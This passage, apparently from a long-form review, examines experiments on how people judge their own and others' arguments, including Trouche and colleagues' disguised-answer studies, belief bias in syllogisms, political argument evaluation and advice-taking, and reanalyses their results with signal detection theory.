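People were stricter with both valid and invalid answers at the judging stage than while writing, but the increase was much larger for invalid answers. While writing, they showed no sign of telling the two apart. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people who gave up an answer while writing had to change it, whereas on the manipulated trial they could give up their real answer by keeping the one on the screen, without examining the argument.

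### What Trouche and colleagues conclude

Trouche and colleagues call the experiments "a very clear demonstration of the selective laziness of reasoning". They think people mostly use their arguments to justify the first answer that came to mind, and are not particularly critical of those arguments when the answer is wrong. When the same people think someone else wrote the arguments, they become more critical and better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

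"The Selective Laziness of Reasoning" predicted that people would judge an argument more strictly when they thought it was a stranger's and also disagreed with its conclusion. It does not claim that a stranger's name is enough. It compares the results to belief bias, in which people are also less strict with conclusions they agree with.

The conclusion also doesn't require people to judge each other's arguments reliably. About two in five of the Non-Detectors who had written an argument for the right answer rejected it when they thought it was a stranger's. In ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber write of the same experiments that people can evaluate the reasons they are given objectively "not always but often enough" to end up changing their minds.

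Trouche and colleagues interpret the results using the argumentative theory, according to which speakers can wait for objections before they improve a weak argument. As part of this interpretation, they suggest that laziness in producing arguments "might not be a flaw but an adaptive feature of reasoning". The experiments did not test this suggestion, since no participant could answer the supposed stranger or hear a reply.

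## How much of the effect is scrutiny and how much is ownership

Owen may have rejected his disguised argument because he read it closely and noticed that facts about apples don't show anything about pears. Or he may have seen an answer recorded as his, assumed he had picked it for a reason, and kept it without giving the stranger's argument much thought. Lombrozo, in an article for New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), gives the first explanation in writing that "we reserve effortful scrutiny for others". But the experiment recorded only whether Owen kept the answer shown as his, and he would have kept it in either case.

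### Keeping an answer without reading the argument

People who had been wrong saw the valid answer labelled as their own, and people who had been right saw an invalid one. Anyone who kept that answer without reading anything would therefore have gone from wrong to right, or from right to wrong. In the first experiment, 64 of the 108 Non-Detectors had been wrong, so if everyone had kept the answer labelled as theirs, 59% would have finished with the right one, and 63% did. In the second experiment, 49 of the 86 had been wrong, so the same calculation gives 57%, and 64% finished with the right answer. Trouche and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from the counts they published.

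The rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people evaluated the arguments well, since people who ignored the arguments would have improved almost as much. The choices of those who accepted the argument confirm this. Across the two experiments, 84 people gave up the answer labelled as theirs and went back to the one they had actually given. Of these, 47 were then right and 37 were wrong. If they had tossed coins, a split at least that uneven would come up about one time in three.

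This comparison is too harsh in one respect, because participants kept only 56% of the answers labelled as theirs in the first experiment and 58% in the second. We can also ask how accurate they would have been if they had kept answers at those rates but ignored the arguments.

| What the Non-Detectors might have done | Right answers, first experiment | Right answers, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
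| Accept every argument | 41% | 43% |
| Keep the labelled answer every time | 59% | 57% |
| Keep it as often as they really did, but at random | 51% | 51% |
| What they really did | 63% | 64% |

If participants had kept the labelled answer at random, accuracy in the first experiment would have risen from 41% to 51%, a little under half of the real improvement. The rest came from keeping that answer more often when the argument against it was bad. This difference is much better evidence that participants evaluated the arguments than the rise in accuracy is. In both experiments, they rejected about two in three of their own arguments for invalid answers but only about two in five of those for valid ones. A habit of keeping one's own answer would have led them to reject both kinds equally often.

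### Putting numbers on strictness and discrimination

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how strict a judge is from how well the judge tells good arguments from bad ones. Suppose Helen tends to find good arguments more convincing than bad ones, but some bad arguments convince her more than some good ones. She accepts any argument she finds convincing enough to pass a certain cutoff. If she raises the cutoff, she becomes stricter and accepts fewer arguments of both kinds, but she gets no better at telling them apart. Her ability to tell them apart depends on how much more convincing she finds good arguments than bad ones, on average. d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures this difference.

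To calculate d′, we need two proportions. A hit is accepting an argument for a valid answer, and a false alarm is accepting one for an invalid answer. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. If someone accepts good and bad arguments equally often, d′ is 0.

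In the second experiment, the Non-Detectors accepted 21 of their 37 disguised arguments for the valid answer (57%) and 15 of their 49 for invalid ones (31%). This gives d′ = z(0.57) − z(0.31) = 0.18 + 0.50, or about 0.7. While writing those arguments, they had kept 76% of their valid quick answers and 80% of their invalid ones. The d′ for that stage is z(0.76) − z(0.80), or about −0.1, which is practically no discrimination.

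The cutoff is minus the average of the two z values for the same proportions. A negative cutoff means the judge leans towards accepting.

| Stage of the second experiment | Accepted or kept, valid | Accepted or kept, invalid | d′ | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an argument | 76% | 80% | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Judging it as a stranger's | 57% | 31% | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both strictness and discrimination increased, as the argumentative theory requires. But a d′ of 0.7 is modest. Someone who judged equal numbers of good and bad arguments at that level, with no bias toward accepting or rejecting them, would be right about 64% of the time. The estimate is also imprecise because the groups were small. Its margin of error is a little over half a point in either direction, and the improvement between the two stages is only about as large as its own margin of error. The first experiment is somewhat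 reassuring, because its judging stage produced a similar d′ of 0.6.

One explanation for the increase in strictness involves no scrutiny. At both stages, the screen showed participants an answer as theirs, and they mostly kept it, 78% of the time while writing and 58% while judging. Keeping it meant accepting their own argument at the writing stage but rejecting that argument at the judging stage, so the same reluctance to change an answer would look like leniency first and strictness later. That reluctance can't explain why they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

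### The right answer was on the screen

Participants may also have discriminated better without finding a flaw in any argument. When Owen judged his bad argument, the screen also showed him the right answer, "some of the fruits are not organic", as his own. He might have recognised that this was correct, or at least safer than claiming that none of the fruits are organic. He would then have kept it without working out what was wrong with the argument for the other answer.

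For Helen, by contrast, the answer under her own name was wrong and the stranger's was right. If she recognised the right answer, she could have switched to it without reading the argument underneath. If enough people did this, they would reject arguments for invalid answers more often than arguments for valid ones, which is what Trouche and colleagues found. Their design can't rule this out, because the answer labelled as the participant's was always right when the argument was bad and wrong when the argument was good.

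Participants who got the problem wrong had already seen the right answer among the five options and passed it over. In the second experiment, they had passed it over twice. But the right answer is easier to recognise when only two answers are under discussion, and people may take an answer more seriously when they believe they chose it.

Recognising a better answer is a useful skill and may be part of how people benefit from disagreement, but it is different from checking a reason. It would not protect Owen against a bad argument unless someone had shown him the right answer.

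Experimenters could separate these explanations by showing another group of participants the same two answers with the same labels, but without the arguments. If this group chose the right answer less often, the difference would show how much the arguments had helped.

It would also help to give people like Owen a different wrong answer in place of the valid one, which is possible because each problem had five options. If Owen still rejected his argument about two times in three, it couldn't be because he recognised the right answer, since neither answer under discussion would be right. If he also chose the valid answer from the remaining options, that would be very good evidence that he had thought the problem through. Neither group was part of the 2016 experiments.

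### The same trick with no argument to judge

Two years later, the same four researchers used the trick on numerical estimates to find out why people give so little weight to advice (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018, *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*). The estimates came without arguments, so participants had no reasoning to scrutinise. In a typical advice experiment, people make an estimate, see someone else's, and then move only 20% to 30% of the way towards it, although averaging the two would usually be more accurate.

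One explanation for why people favor their own estimate over an adviser's is that they know the reasons behind only their own. If so, they should prefer the estimate they actually made even when it is labeled as someone else's, because they made it only minutes earlier and their reasons for it should still seem persuasive.

Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries by choosing a number from 0 to 100. They then saw each question again with their own estimate and another participant's, and could revise their answer. On most questions, their own estimates were labeled correctly, and the "other participant's" estimate was the true life expectancy. On one or two questions, the experimenters presented participants' own estimate as the other person's and a false one as their own.

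The researchers measured how far people moved with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |f − i| / |a − i|

Here i is the initial estimate, a is the advice, and f is the final estimate. On the manipulated questions, i is the false estimate that participants believed was theirs, and a is their real one. Suppose Helen put life expectancy in Brazil at 66 years, but the screen now shows 76 as her estimate and 66 as someone else's. If she settles on 72, she has moved 4 years out of a possible 10, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the other estimate, 1 means she adopted it, and 0.5 means she chose the midpoint. Anything below 0.5 means she favoured the number labelled as hers over the number she really gave.

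In the first of four experiments, the experimenters made up the false estimate. The average weight of advice was 0.39 on the manipulated question and 0.23 on the ordinary ones. So people favoured the made-up number, but less strongly than they favoured their real estimates.

Familiarity may have reduced participants' preference for the number labelled as their own. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have come across it before, and participants had already seen the disguised number but not the made-up one. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore swapped two of each participant's own estimates. If Helen had said 84 for Japan and 70 for Russia, the question about Japan would show 70 as her earlier estimate and 84 as someone else's, and the question about Russia would do the reverse. Both numbers were now familiar, and the weight of advice fell to 0.26. At that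 weight, Helen would revise her supposed estimate for Japan from 70 to about 74, still ten years below her real estimate.

The third experiment used the same swap but lowered both numbers by one, so that neither would look familiar. The fourth repeated the swap with instructions to answer as quickly as possible.

| Experiment | Non-Detectors | Weight of advice, ordinary questions | Weight of advice, manipulated questions |
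|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Made-up estimate | 76 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2. Swapped estimates | 84 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3. Swapped and lowered by one | 33 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4. Swapped, under time pressure | 37 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

In all four experiments, the weight on the manipulated questions was significantly below 0.5, so people consistently favoured the estimate labelled as theirs. Remembering good reasons for that estimate can't explain this, since any reasons they had supported the other number.

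Participants might have made up new reasons for the false estimate once they saw it. The fourth experiment tested this by giving them less time. The weight of advice didn't rise under time pressure, and at least half of the participants in the analysis didn't move at all on the manipulated questions. But the pressure was mild. People took an average of 5.4 seconds per answer, compared with 6.3 seconds for the participants in the second experiment who typed their answers in the same way, and five seconds is enough to think of a reason for an estimate. A more telling result is that people who took longer didn't favour the labelled estimate any more than people who answered quickly.

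A high opinion of their own ability doesn't seem to explain people's behavior either. Trouche and colleagues found no relation between how accurate people were and how much they discounted advice. This evidence is indirect, though, because they didn't ask people how good they thought they were. Soll and Mannes had asked people this in an earlier experiment, *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011). They found that neither inflated self-regard nor better access to one's own reasons adequately explained why people overweight their own opinions. Their participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates, but averaged the numbers when combining other people's. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) similarly argue that the bias in how people weigh advice comes from holding a prior opinion.

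Trouche and colleagues propose that people evolved a tendency to discount what others tell them when it conflicts with their own beliefs, unless they have reason to trust the speaker or hear a good argument. They call this "vigilant conservatism". On this account, scrutiny and ownership both contribute to the 2016 results. People infer what they believe from the label, and they keep that belief unless the argument is good enough to change their minds.

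If this is right, some of the people who rejected their own syllogism arguments would have kept the labelled answer regardless of the argument. We can't tell how many from the 2018 results, because someone torn between 66 and 76 years can settle on 72, while someone torn between "some" and "none" has to choose one.

### Whether real ownership still matters

The 2018 experiments suggest that a label can override the fact that an opinion is really one's own. An earlier study, Harvey and Harries (2004), *Effects of judges' forecasting on their later combination of forecasts*, found that the real source matters too. Participants combined forecasts from four advisers. One of the four was either the participant's own earlier forecast or another person's, and the experimenters labelled it as either the participant's or someone else's, so two of the four combinations had false labels.

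Trouche and colleagues report that participants gave a forecast less weight only when it both came from someone else and was labeled as someone else's. They gave equal weight to forecasts in the other three combinations of source and label. A forecast therefore received the greater weight if the participant had either made it or seen it labeled as their own.

This seems to conflict with the 2018 results, where people gave their own estimates less weight when these were labelled as a stranger's. But Harvey and Harries never made participants choose between an opinion that was really theirs and one that only had their name on it. In the 2018 experiments, participants had to make that choice, and they favoured the one with their name on it. They still gave their own mislabelled estimates more weight than real advice, and the difference was significant in the first three experiments. This could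 be because the estimates really were theirs, or because they had seen the numbers before.

An argument that Owen wrote ten minutes ago may likewise appeal to him a little more than a real stranger's, because it uses his words and his way of thinking. If so, the disguise only partly worked, and people would have rejected equally weak arguments from real strangers even more often than 56% or 58% of the time. This familiarity would work against the effect of the label on the answer, which encouraged people to reject the argument.

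Calling a theory someone's own can also affect how they weigh evidence for it, even if they had no part in devising it. In *The SPOT Effect*, Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides (2017) gave people a theory about which of two imaginary alien species preyed on the other, and described it as either the participant's theory or somebody else's, such as "Alex's". Participants read several pieces of evidence and rated how likely the theory was to be true after each one. They gave higher ratings when the theory was supposedly theirs.

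These participants can't have remembered any reasons of their own, and they had no history of defending the theory. But the effect was small. Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016) quotes the researchers' estimates, which range from 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations across the three experiments. A label alone seems to bias people's judgement of evidence slightly, so it is doubtful that labelling could explain all of the results with the syllogisms.

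### The people who were left

The main results of the 2016 experiments all came from the Non-Detectors, who were worse at solving the problems than the Detectors, the people who said they had noticed the trick. The published percentages imply that a little over 60% of Detectors had solved the problem in the first experiment and a little over 70% in the second.

The Non-Detectors also seem to have been less sure of their answers. In the second experiment, 19 of the 86 changed their quick answer while writing an argument for it. The paper reports 23 changes among all 164 participants. If both figures refer to the same problem, as the totals suggest, only 4 of the other 78 people changed their answer. Someone who wavered between "some" and "none" could easily accept either as the answer they had given, and would need little persuading to favour one over the other. Many of the rejected arguments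 may therefore have been ones that their writers never found very convincing, so the results are weaker evidence about arguments that people firmly believe.

Excluding the Detectors may also have made the remaining participants look worse at recognising good arguments. People who fully understood the right answer were probably the most likely to notice when the screen said they had given a different one. Those who remained in the group with valid answers would then include more lucky guessers, whose arguments were weak. In that case, some of the 41% to 43% who rejected an argument for the valid answer were right to do so.

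The Detectors' results give little reason to think that better solvers are much more critical of their own arguments. The 78 Detectors made only 4 changes to their answers while writing, but most were already right and had no need to revise.

Some Non-Detectors may also have noticed the trick without admitting it, or half noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for such people by measuring participants' pupils, which widen when something surprises them. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs, asked which was more beautiful, and on eight occasions presented the photograph that the participant had not chosen as the one they had. Participants mentioned 56% of these swaps at the time. When the researchers later showed them all the pairs and asked which had been swapped, they picked out 84%.

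Participants' pupils widened at the swaps, including those they didn't mention. Of the ten participants who never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. A second experiment used black-and-white photographs of faces, and its 23 participants were much worse at picking out the swaps later. Grassi and colleagues estimate that, across both experiments, people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report.

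People may notice a swap but keep quiet out of politeness or confusion, which is a serious problem for studies that count only what people say at the time. It is less serious for the 2016 experiments, because Trouche and colleagues described the trick at the end, which gave most of these people a chance to speak up, and excluded everyone who said they had noticed it. But in the experiment with faces, people's pupils also widened at swaps that they neither mentioned at the time nor picked out afterwards, so some people who sincerely deny noticing anything may still have registered that something was wrong. We can't assume that the 65.5% applies to the 2016 experiments, because photographs are very different from written arguments and eight swaps are harder to miss than one.

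People can also miss a swap and still remember their original answer. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic they found 20 faces on a ten-point scale. The researchers secretly changed three of each person's ratings by three points, and participants noticed 107 of the 264 changes. The researchers then told them that some ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals. Participants gave the exact original for 52% of the changes they had noticed and 43% of those they had missed, not a significant difference. They gave the false rating only about 3% of the time. Some may have rated the faces again instead of remembering their ratings, but either way the false rating had not replaced their own opinion.

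So a Non-Detector in the syllogism experiments may still have had some memory of her real answer, which could have biased the results in either direction. If she dimly recognised the stranger's argument as her own, she would probably have been more likely to accept it, and the reported rejection rate for strangers' arguments would be too low. But if she thought the odd answer on the screen was part of the exercise, she might have gone along with it, as many of Grassi's participants did, and the reported rate would be too high.

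### Replication

No other team appears to have published a direct replication of the 2016 experiments. The second experiment partially replicated the first by repeating the judging stage with new participants. The 2018 study repeated the trick four times, but it had no arguments for people to judge, so it can't confirm that people are better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they think someone else wrote them.

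The two 2016 experiments had 194 Non-Detectors in total. They rejected 76 of 113 arguments for invalid answers (67%) and 34 of 81 for valid ones (42%). The combined d′ is about 0.65 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3 to 1.0), so we can be fairly confident that their choices at the judging stage were better than chance. But more participants would not settle whether they were judging the arguments or recognising the right answer, so a replication would be much more informative if it included a group who saw no argument.

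## When people scrutinise other people's arguments

In the disguise experiments, the stranger always disagreed with the participant, so people may have been reacting to the stranger, the disagreement, or both. Research on belief bias helps here because it varies only the argument. The arguments aren't attributed to anyone, and no answer is presented as the reader's own.

### The same argument for a different conclusion

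Evans and colleagues put their arguments in passages of about 80 words that read like news articles. One passage included the premises that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. It follows that some police dogs are not highly trained, which a separate group of people found fairly hard to believe. It does not follow that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs, though the same group readily believed it. By swapping the terms in the premises, the researchers also made a valid argument for the believable conclusion and an invalid one for the unbelievable conclusion. They told participants to assume that the passage was true and to say whether the conclusion necessarily followed.

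The table shows how often people accepted each kind of argument.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

People judged the arguments well when logic and their beliefs agreed. When the two conflicted, they accepted most of the invalid arguments for conclusions they believed, but only about half of the valid arguments for conclusions they didn't believe.

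Psychologists call this an interaction between belief and logic, because the effect of one depends on the other. In the second experiment, people accepted valid arguments 20 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was believable, and 49 points more often when it wasn't. The first and third experiments had the same pattern, though in the third the interaction fell just short of statistical significance.

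People were therefore stricter with conclusions they disbelieved, and also more accurate. Half of the arguments were valid, so someone who accepted all of them would have been right half the time. Across the three experiments, participants were right 50%, 60% and 62% of the time when the conclusions were believable, and 69%, 75% and 73% of the time when they were unbelievable. In the second experiment, d′ works out at about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones. These values are rough because d′ depends on assumptions about the shape of the bell curves, and those assumptions matter more when people accept almost everything or almost nothing.

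The results fit the agreement claim much better than the source claim. Participants accepted at least 66% of the invalid arguments whose conclusions they believed. If people checked an argument strictly just because somebody else wrote it, they should have rejected these arguments as well. We can't tell from these experiments whether people are even more lenient with their own arguments, because no participant judged their own.

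### Does disagreement make people check?

The obvious explanation is that people accept a conclusion they agree with, and examine the argument only if they disagree. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this "selective scrutiny" in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. It is almost the same idea as selective laziness. Evans and colleagues had suggested it in 1983, but their own evidence led them to prefer other explanations.

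Evans and colleagues asked 48 of their participants to think aloud. Some began with the conclusion and then turned to the premises. If disbelief prompts people to check the premises, they should have done this much more often for unbelievable conclusions, but they did it 31% of the time for those and 27% of the time for believable ones. Participants mentioned only the conclusion 38% of the time when it was unbelievable and 43% of the time when it was believable. Evans and colleagues thought these differences were too small to explain such a large interaction between validity and belief. People who worked forwards from the premises also showed the interaction. They sided with their beliefs 54% of the time when an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, but only 30% of the time when a valid argument had an unbelievable one.

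People may instead check both kinds of argument but misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow, which Newstead and colleagues call "misinterpreted necessity". The passage about dogs neither proves nor contradicts the claim that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. A reader who notices this might feel free to go by what she already believes, which she can't do when the premises prove an unbelievable conclusion. Evans and colleagues also suspected that their materials affected the results. People had rated the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle, so participants' beliefs may have inclined them more strongly to accept the believable conclusions than to reject the unbelievable ones.

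Two later studies used timing to look for signs that people check arguments whose conclusions they agree with. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* measured how long people inspected each problem, and argues that belief and logic work in parallel and that people need extra time when they notice the two conflict. If so, a bad argument can slow people down even when they agree with its conclusion.

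In *On being drawn to different types of arguments* (2024), 249 people in the United Kingdom judged 48 everyday arguments as strong or weak. The topics were the death penalty, climate change and compensation for victims of online fraud. People made more errors when an argument's strength conflicted with their own opinion. But on those arguments, they took about as long to answer incorrectly as correctly, and their mouse movements showed just as much hesitation. If they had made these errors because they answered without checking the argument, we would expect the errors to be faster.

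Disagreement clearly changes how people judge an argument, but the evidence that it makes them start checking is weaker. People may also check arguments they agree with, but hold the ones they dislike to a stricter standard.

### Arguments that change minds

Scrutinising other people's arguments is only useful if people still accept the good ones. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar ones. After each answer, the students read an argument from an earlier participant. One argument for the wrong answer was that the bat costs a dollar and the total is $1.10, so the ball has to cost ten cents. Students who had answered wrongly switched to the right answer in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for it. Students who had answered correctly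 kept their answer in all 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

Some students happened to get an argument for the answer they had already given, and only one of them changed her mind. So students who already believed the answer was ten cents almost never discovered their mistake from a stranger's bad argument for that answer, as the agreement claim predicts.

People who have worked out the right answer have good reason to ignore an argument against it, so the students' results don't prove that they judged the arguments well. The researchers avoided this problem by using the puzzle about whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Most people wrongly say we can't tell. Of 166 people who gave this answer online, 65 (39%) switched to "yes" after reading an argument that worked through both cases, and 62 of them could then explain why it was right.

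The researchers next showed people two arguments, one for "yes" and one for "we can't tell". Of 50 people who had wrongly answered "we can't tell", 21 switched to "yes". Another group saw the same arguments but a slightly different question, whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. For this question, "we can't tell" is correct and the argument for "yes" no longer works. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly accepted that argument. Both groups had started with the same answer and read the same arguments, so people were almost certainly responding to whether the argument was sound.

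This is better evidence of discrimination than the disguise experiments, because those left open whether people had judged an argument or just recognised the right answer. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier tested something close to this question in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*. In large groups, the surprising right answer to a puzzle spread when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

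Face-to-face discussion was more effective than a single written argument. Trouche, Sander and Mercier had Swiss students answer the marriage puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the groups they analysed, at least one member had started with the right answer. All 11 groups adopted it, including five in which a single student had to persuade everyone else. In four of the 11, the most confident member had initially been wrong. The researchers left out one group that had rejected a member's right answer, because the group had reasonably objected that a widower might be neither married nor unmarried.

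The students also seem to have understood what persuaded them. Afterwards, 39% solved two new puzzles on their own. The right answer to one of them was "we can't tell", so these students couldn't have succeeded by always saying yes.

Confidence made little difference to whether people changed their minds. In the online experiment, 42% of the people who were more confident in their wrong answer switched, compared with 36% of those who were less confident, but the difference was not significant. Trouche, Shao and Mercier again found, in *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (2019), that people's confidence in their answer didn't affect how they judged an argument against it. Mercier and Sperber cited this study as preliminary evidence that trust in the source doesn't matter either.

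In four published experiments, trust in the source sometimes made a difference. The researchers concluded from people's response times and their success with new problems that trust affected how many times people considered an argument, but not how they judged it when they did. For example, someone might reread a puzzling argument from a person she trusts but give up on the same argument from a person she doesn't.

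In the 2014 experiments, more than half of the people who read a sound argument still kept their wrong answer. Mercier and Sperber discuss a puzzle that may help explain why. A man buys a horse for £60, sells it for £70, buys it back for £80 and sells it again for £90. He makes £10 on each sale, so his profit is £20. Some people subtract £10 because he bought the horse back for £10 more than he had sold it for. Macchi and Bagassi found in 2015 that seeing the correct calculation didn't change these people's minds unless the explanation also addressed their mistake. Mercier and Sperber point out that these people had already done the correct calculation and then added a wrong step. They could agree with every line of the argument and still see no reason to drop that step.

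### Political arguments

People look much less fair when the arguments are about politics or other subjects they care about. Evans and colleagues mention a 1979 study by Lord, Lepper and Ross, who found that people took research at face value when it supported their beliefs and criticised its methods when it didn't. In 1996 Edwards and Smith described a "disconfirmation bias", in which people work to refute arguments against their beliefs, looking only for faults, and so judge those arguments weaker.

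Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, compared how much people's beliefs and an argument's quality affect their judgement of it. They asked Americans how true they found claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." and had them rate an argument about each claim. The good arguments offered statistics or causes as evidence. The bad ones had flaws such as restating the claim or pointing out that it was popular. People rated the good arguments higher, but whether they agreed with an argument mattered roughly three times as much as its quality, according to Hedrih (2025) in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. It made no difference whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments.

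The ratio of belief's effect to that of argument quality varies between experiments. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), 112 people rated arguments on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than bad ones. Each step towards agreement on a seven-point belief scale added 0.20 points. The difference from one end of that scale to the other was therefore 1.2 points, a little under twice the effect of quality.

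Any such ratio depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments, and it compares people with the most extreme opinions. A two-step difference in belief accounts for 0.4 points, less than the difference between a good argument and a bad one.

The bad arguments weren't always obviously bad, either. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) included some that placed evidence against the conclusion between two pieces of evidence for it. People rated these below the good arguments but above arguments that relied on a famous person's endorsement. The inconsistent arguments never explained why the conclusion held despite the evidence against it, but a reader might reasonably give a writer credit for admitting a point against their own side.

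In one of Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of such an argument used nearly the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants preferred the version that matched their own politics. As in the experiments on syllogisms, people judged nearly the same material differently depending on its conclusion.

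The London researchers also looked for an interaction between belief and argument quality but, unlike in the syllogism experiments, didn't find one. Disagreeing with a conclusion made people harsher, but they told good arguments from bad ones about equally well whether or not they agreed. This is a problem for the argumentative theory, which predicts that disagreement should also make people better at telling them apart. The experiments may have missed a small interaction, but they showed nothing like the large one that Evans and colleagues found.

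Readers may add supporting points they already know to an argument they agree with and give the argument credit for them, but this is unlikely to be the main reason belief affects their judgements. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested this explanation with a surprise memory test. If readers had added points, they should have falsely remembered reading extra ones that fit their beliefs, but belief didn't affect their memory consistently across the arguments.

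### Why the results differ

Anyone can verify the answer to the marriage puzzle from three short sentences. In problems of this kind, which Mercier and Sperber call demonstrative, a reader who follows each step of a sound argument has nothing left to dispute. An argument about abortion or gun control depends on facts the reader can't check on the spot and on how she weighs different values, so she can follow it perfectly and still have grounds to reject it.

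People also have more at stake in their political opinions than in their answers to puzzles. Someone who says we can't tell whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one formed that opinion a minute ago and loses nothing by giving it up. But she may have held her opinion on abortion for twenty years and share it with most of her friends. The experiments on puzzles and politics differed in both ways, so we can't be sure which matters more.

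The syllogisms help a little, because they have demonstrable answers but their conclusions can clash with things people have known for years. People accepted about half of the valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions and about a tenth of the invalid ones. For the marriage puzzle, they accepted a sound argument against their answer 39% to 49% of the time and an unsound one 4% of the time. The tasks aren't strictly comparable, but in both, people resisted unwelcome arguments while still telling sound from unsound. This suggests that a demonstrable answer matters a good deal even when it contradicts an old belief. However, the syllogisms' conclusions, such as that some police dogs are badly trained, don't bear on anyone's politics. A better test would use a watertight argument for a politically unwelcome conclusion.

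The studies also measured different things. Trouche, Sander and Mercier recorded whether people changed their answers, while the London researchers recorded how good people thought an argument was. A person could think an argument was poor and still be slightly persuaded by it, or think it was good and still keep their answer.

### When it is reasonable to discount an argument

Some of what looks like bias may be good reasoning. In Bayesian theories, a person starts with a degree of belief and adjusts it according to how much more likely the new evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues acknowledge that, under Hahn and Oaksford's 2007 Bayesian model, prior beliefs *should* considerably affect how good an argument seems.

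Suppose Helen is 95% sure that a herbal tea doesn't cure colds, and then reads a report of a trial that found it does. She thinks that 80% of reports on herbal teas come from sound trials, which always get the right answer, and 20% from careless ones, which get it right half the time. Imagine 1,000 reports, each on a different tea that she doubts just as much. If her doubts are justified, 50 of the teas work and 950 don't. The 800 sound trials will report 40 successes, and the 200 careless ones will report 100.

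So only 40 of the 140 reports of success (29%) come from sound trials, compared with 760 of the 860 reports of failure (88%). Helen is entitled to suspect the report that contradicts her, even before she reads about the trial's methods, and to look harder for its flaws.

She should not ignore the report. The tea works in 45 of the 140 cases with a positive report, including five where the trial was careless but happened to be right. Her confidence should therefore rise from 5% to 32%, and keeping it at 5% would be stubborn. She would also be wrong to dismiss the report because of her belief and then treat it as another bad report that supports that belief, because she would be counting the same belief twice.

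This defence only works if her 95% is justified. If she got it from a friend who dislikes herbal tea, the same calculation will keep her from correcting a mistake. The experiments on political arguments didn't test whether participants had good grounds for their opinions, so we can't tell how much of the discounting was reasonable. This is true even of the nearly identical arguments, because a participant who trusted the sentences favouring her own side more than the others could honestly conclude that the same evidence supported her side.

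A Bayesian defence of belief bias in syllogisms is harder, because the instructions tell people to assume that the premises are true. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* reports an experiment that dropped this all-or-nothing standard and tested whether people's degrees of belief were consistent with the laws of probability. For most of the arguments, they were consistent more often than chance would predict, whether or not the premises were believable. The most common error was being too doubtful of arguments with unbelievable premises. So the Bayesian account can justify some of people's resistance to unwelcome arguments, but people seem to resist them somewhat more than it justifies.

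### Readers who have no opinion

If disagreement makes people strict and agreement makes them lenient, it isn't obvious how they will treat an argument on a question they have never considered. The closest evidence comes from research on advice. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) asked 67 students to estimate the calories in various foods. Half made their own estimate, saw five other people's, and then gave a final answer. The other half saw six other people's estimates for a food identified only as "D" or "K", so they couldn't form an opinion of their own.

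The students who had made an estimate kept it unchanged 52.5% of the time. Those who didn't know the food settled on the first estimate in their list only 12.3% of the time, and gave all six estimates roughly equal weight. They were less confident in their answers but more accurate, missing the true figure by an average of 66 calories, compared with 76 for the students who knew the food.

In a second study, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel told one group the name of the food but didn't ask for a first estimate. This group did no better than the students who had made one, and their answers were much further from the average of the advice than those of the group who didn't know the food. Knowing the food seems to have been enough for people to form an estimate and favour advice close to it, even though they weren't asked for one.

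People can set their own opinions aside to some extent. In a follow-up, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had people who already held an opinion answer from another person's perspective. These participants weighed the available estimates more evenly and were more accurate than when they answered as themselves.

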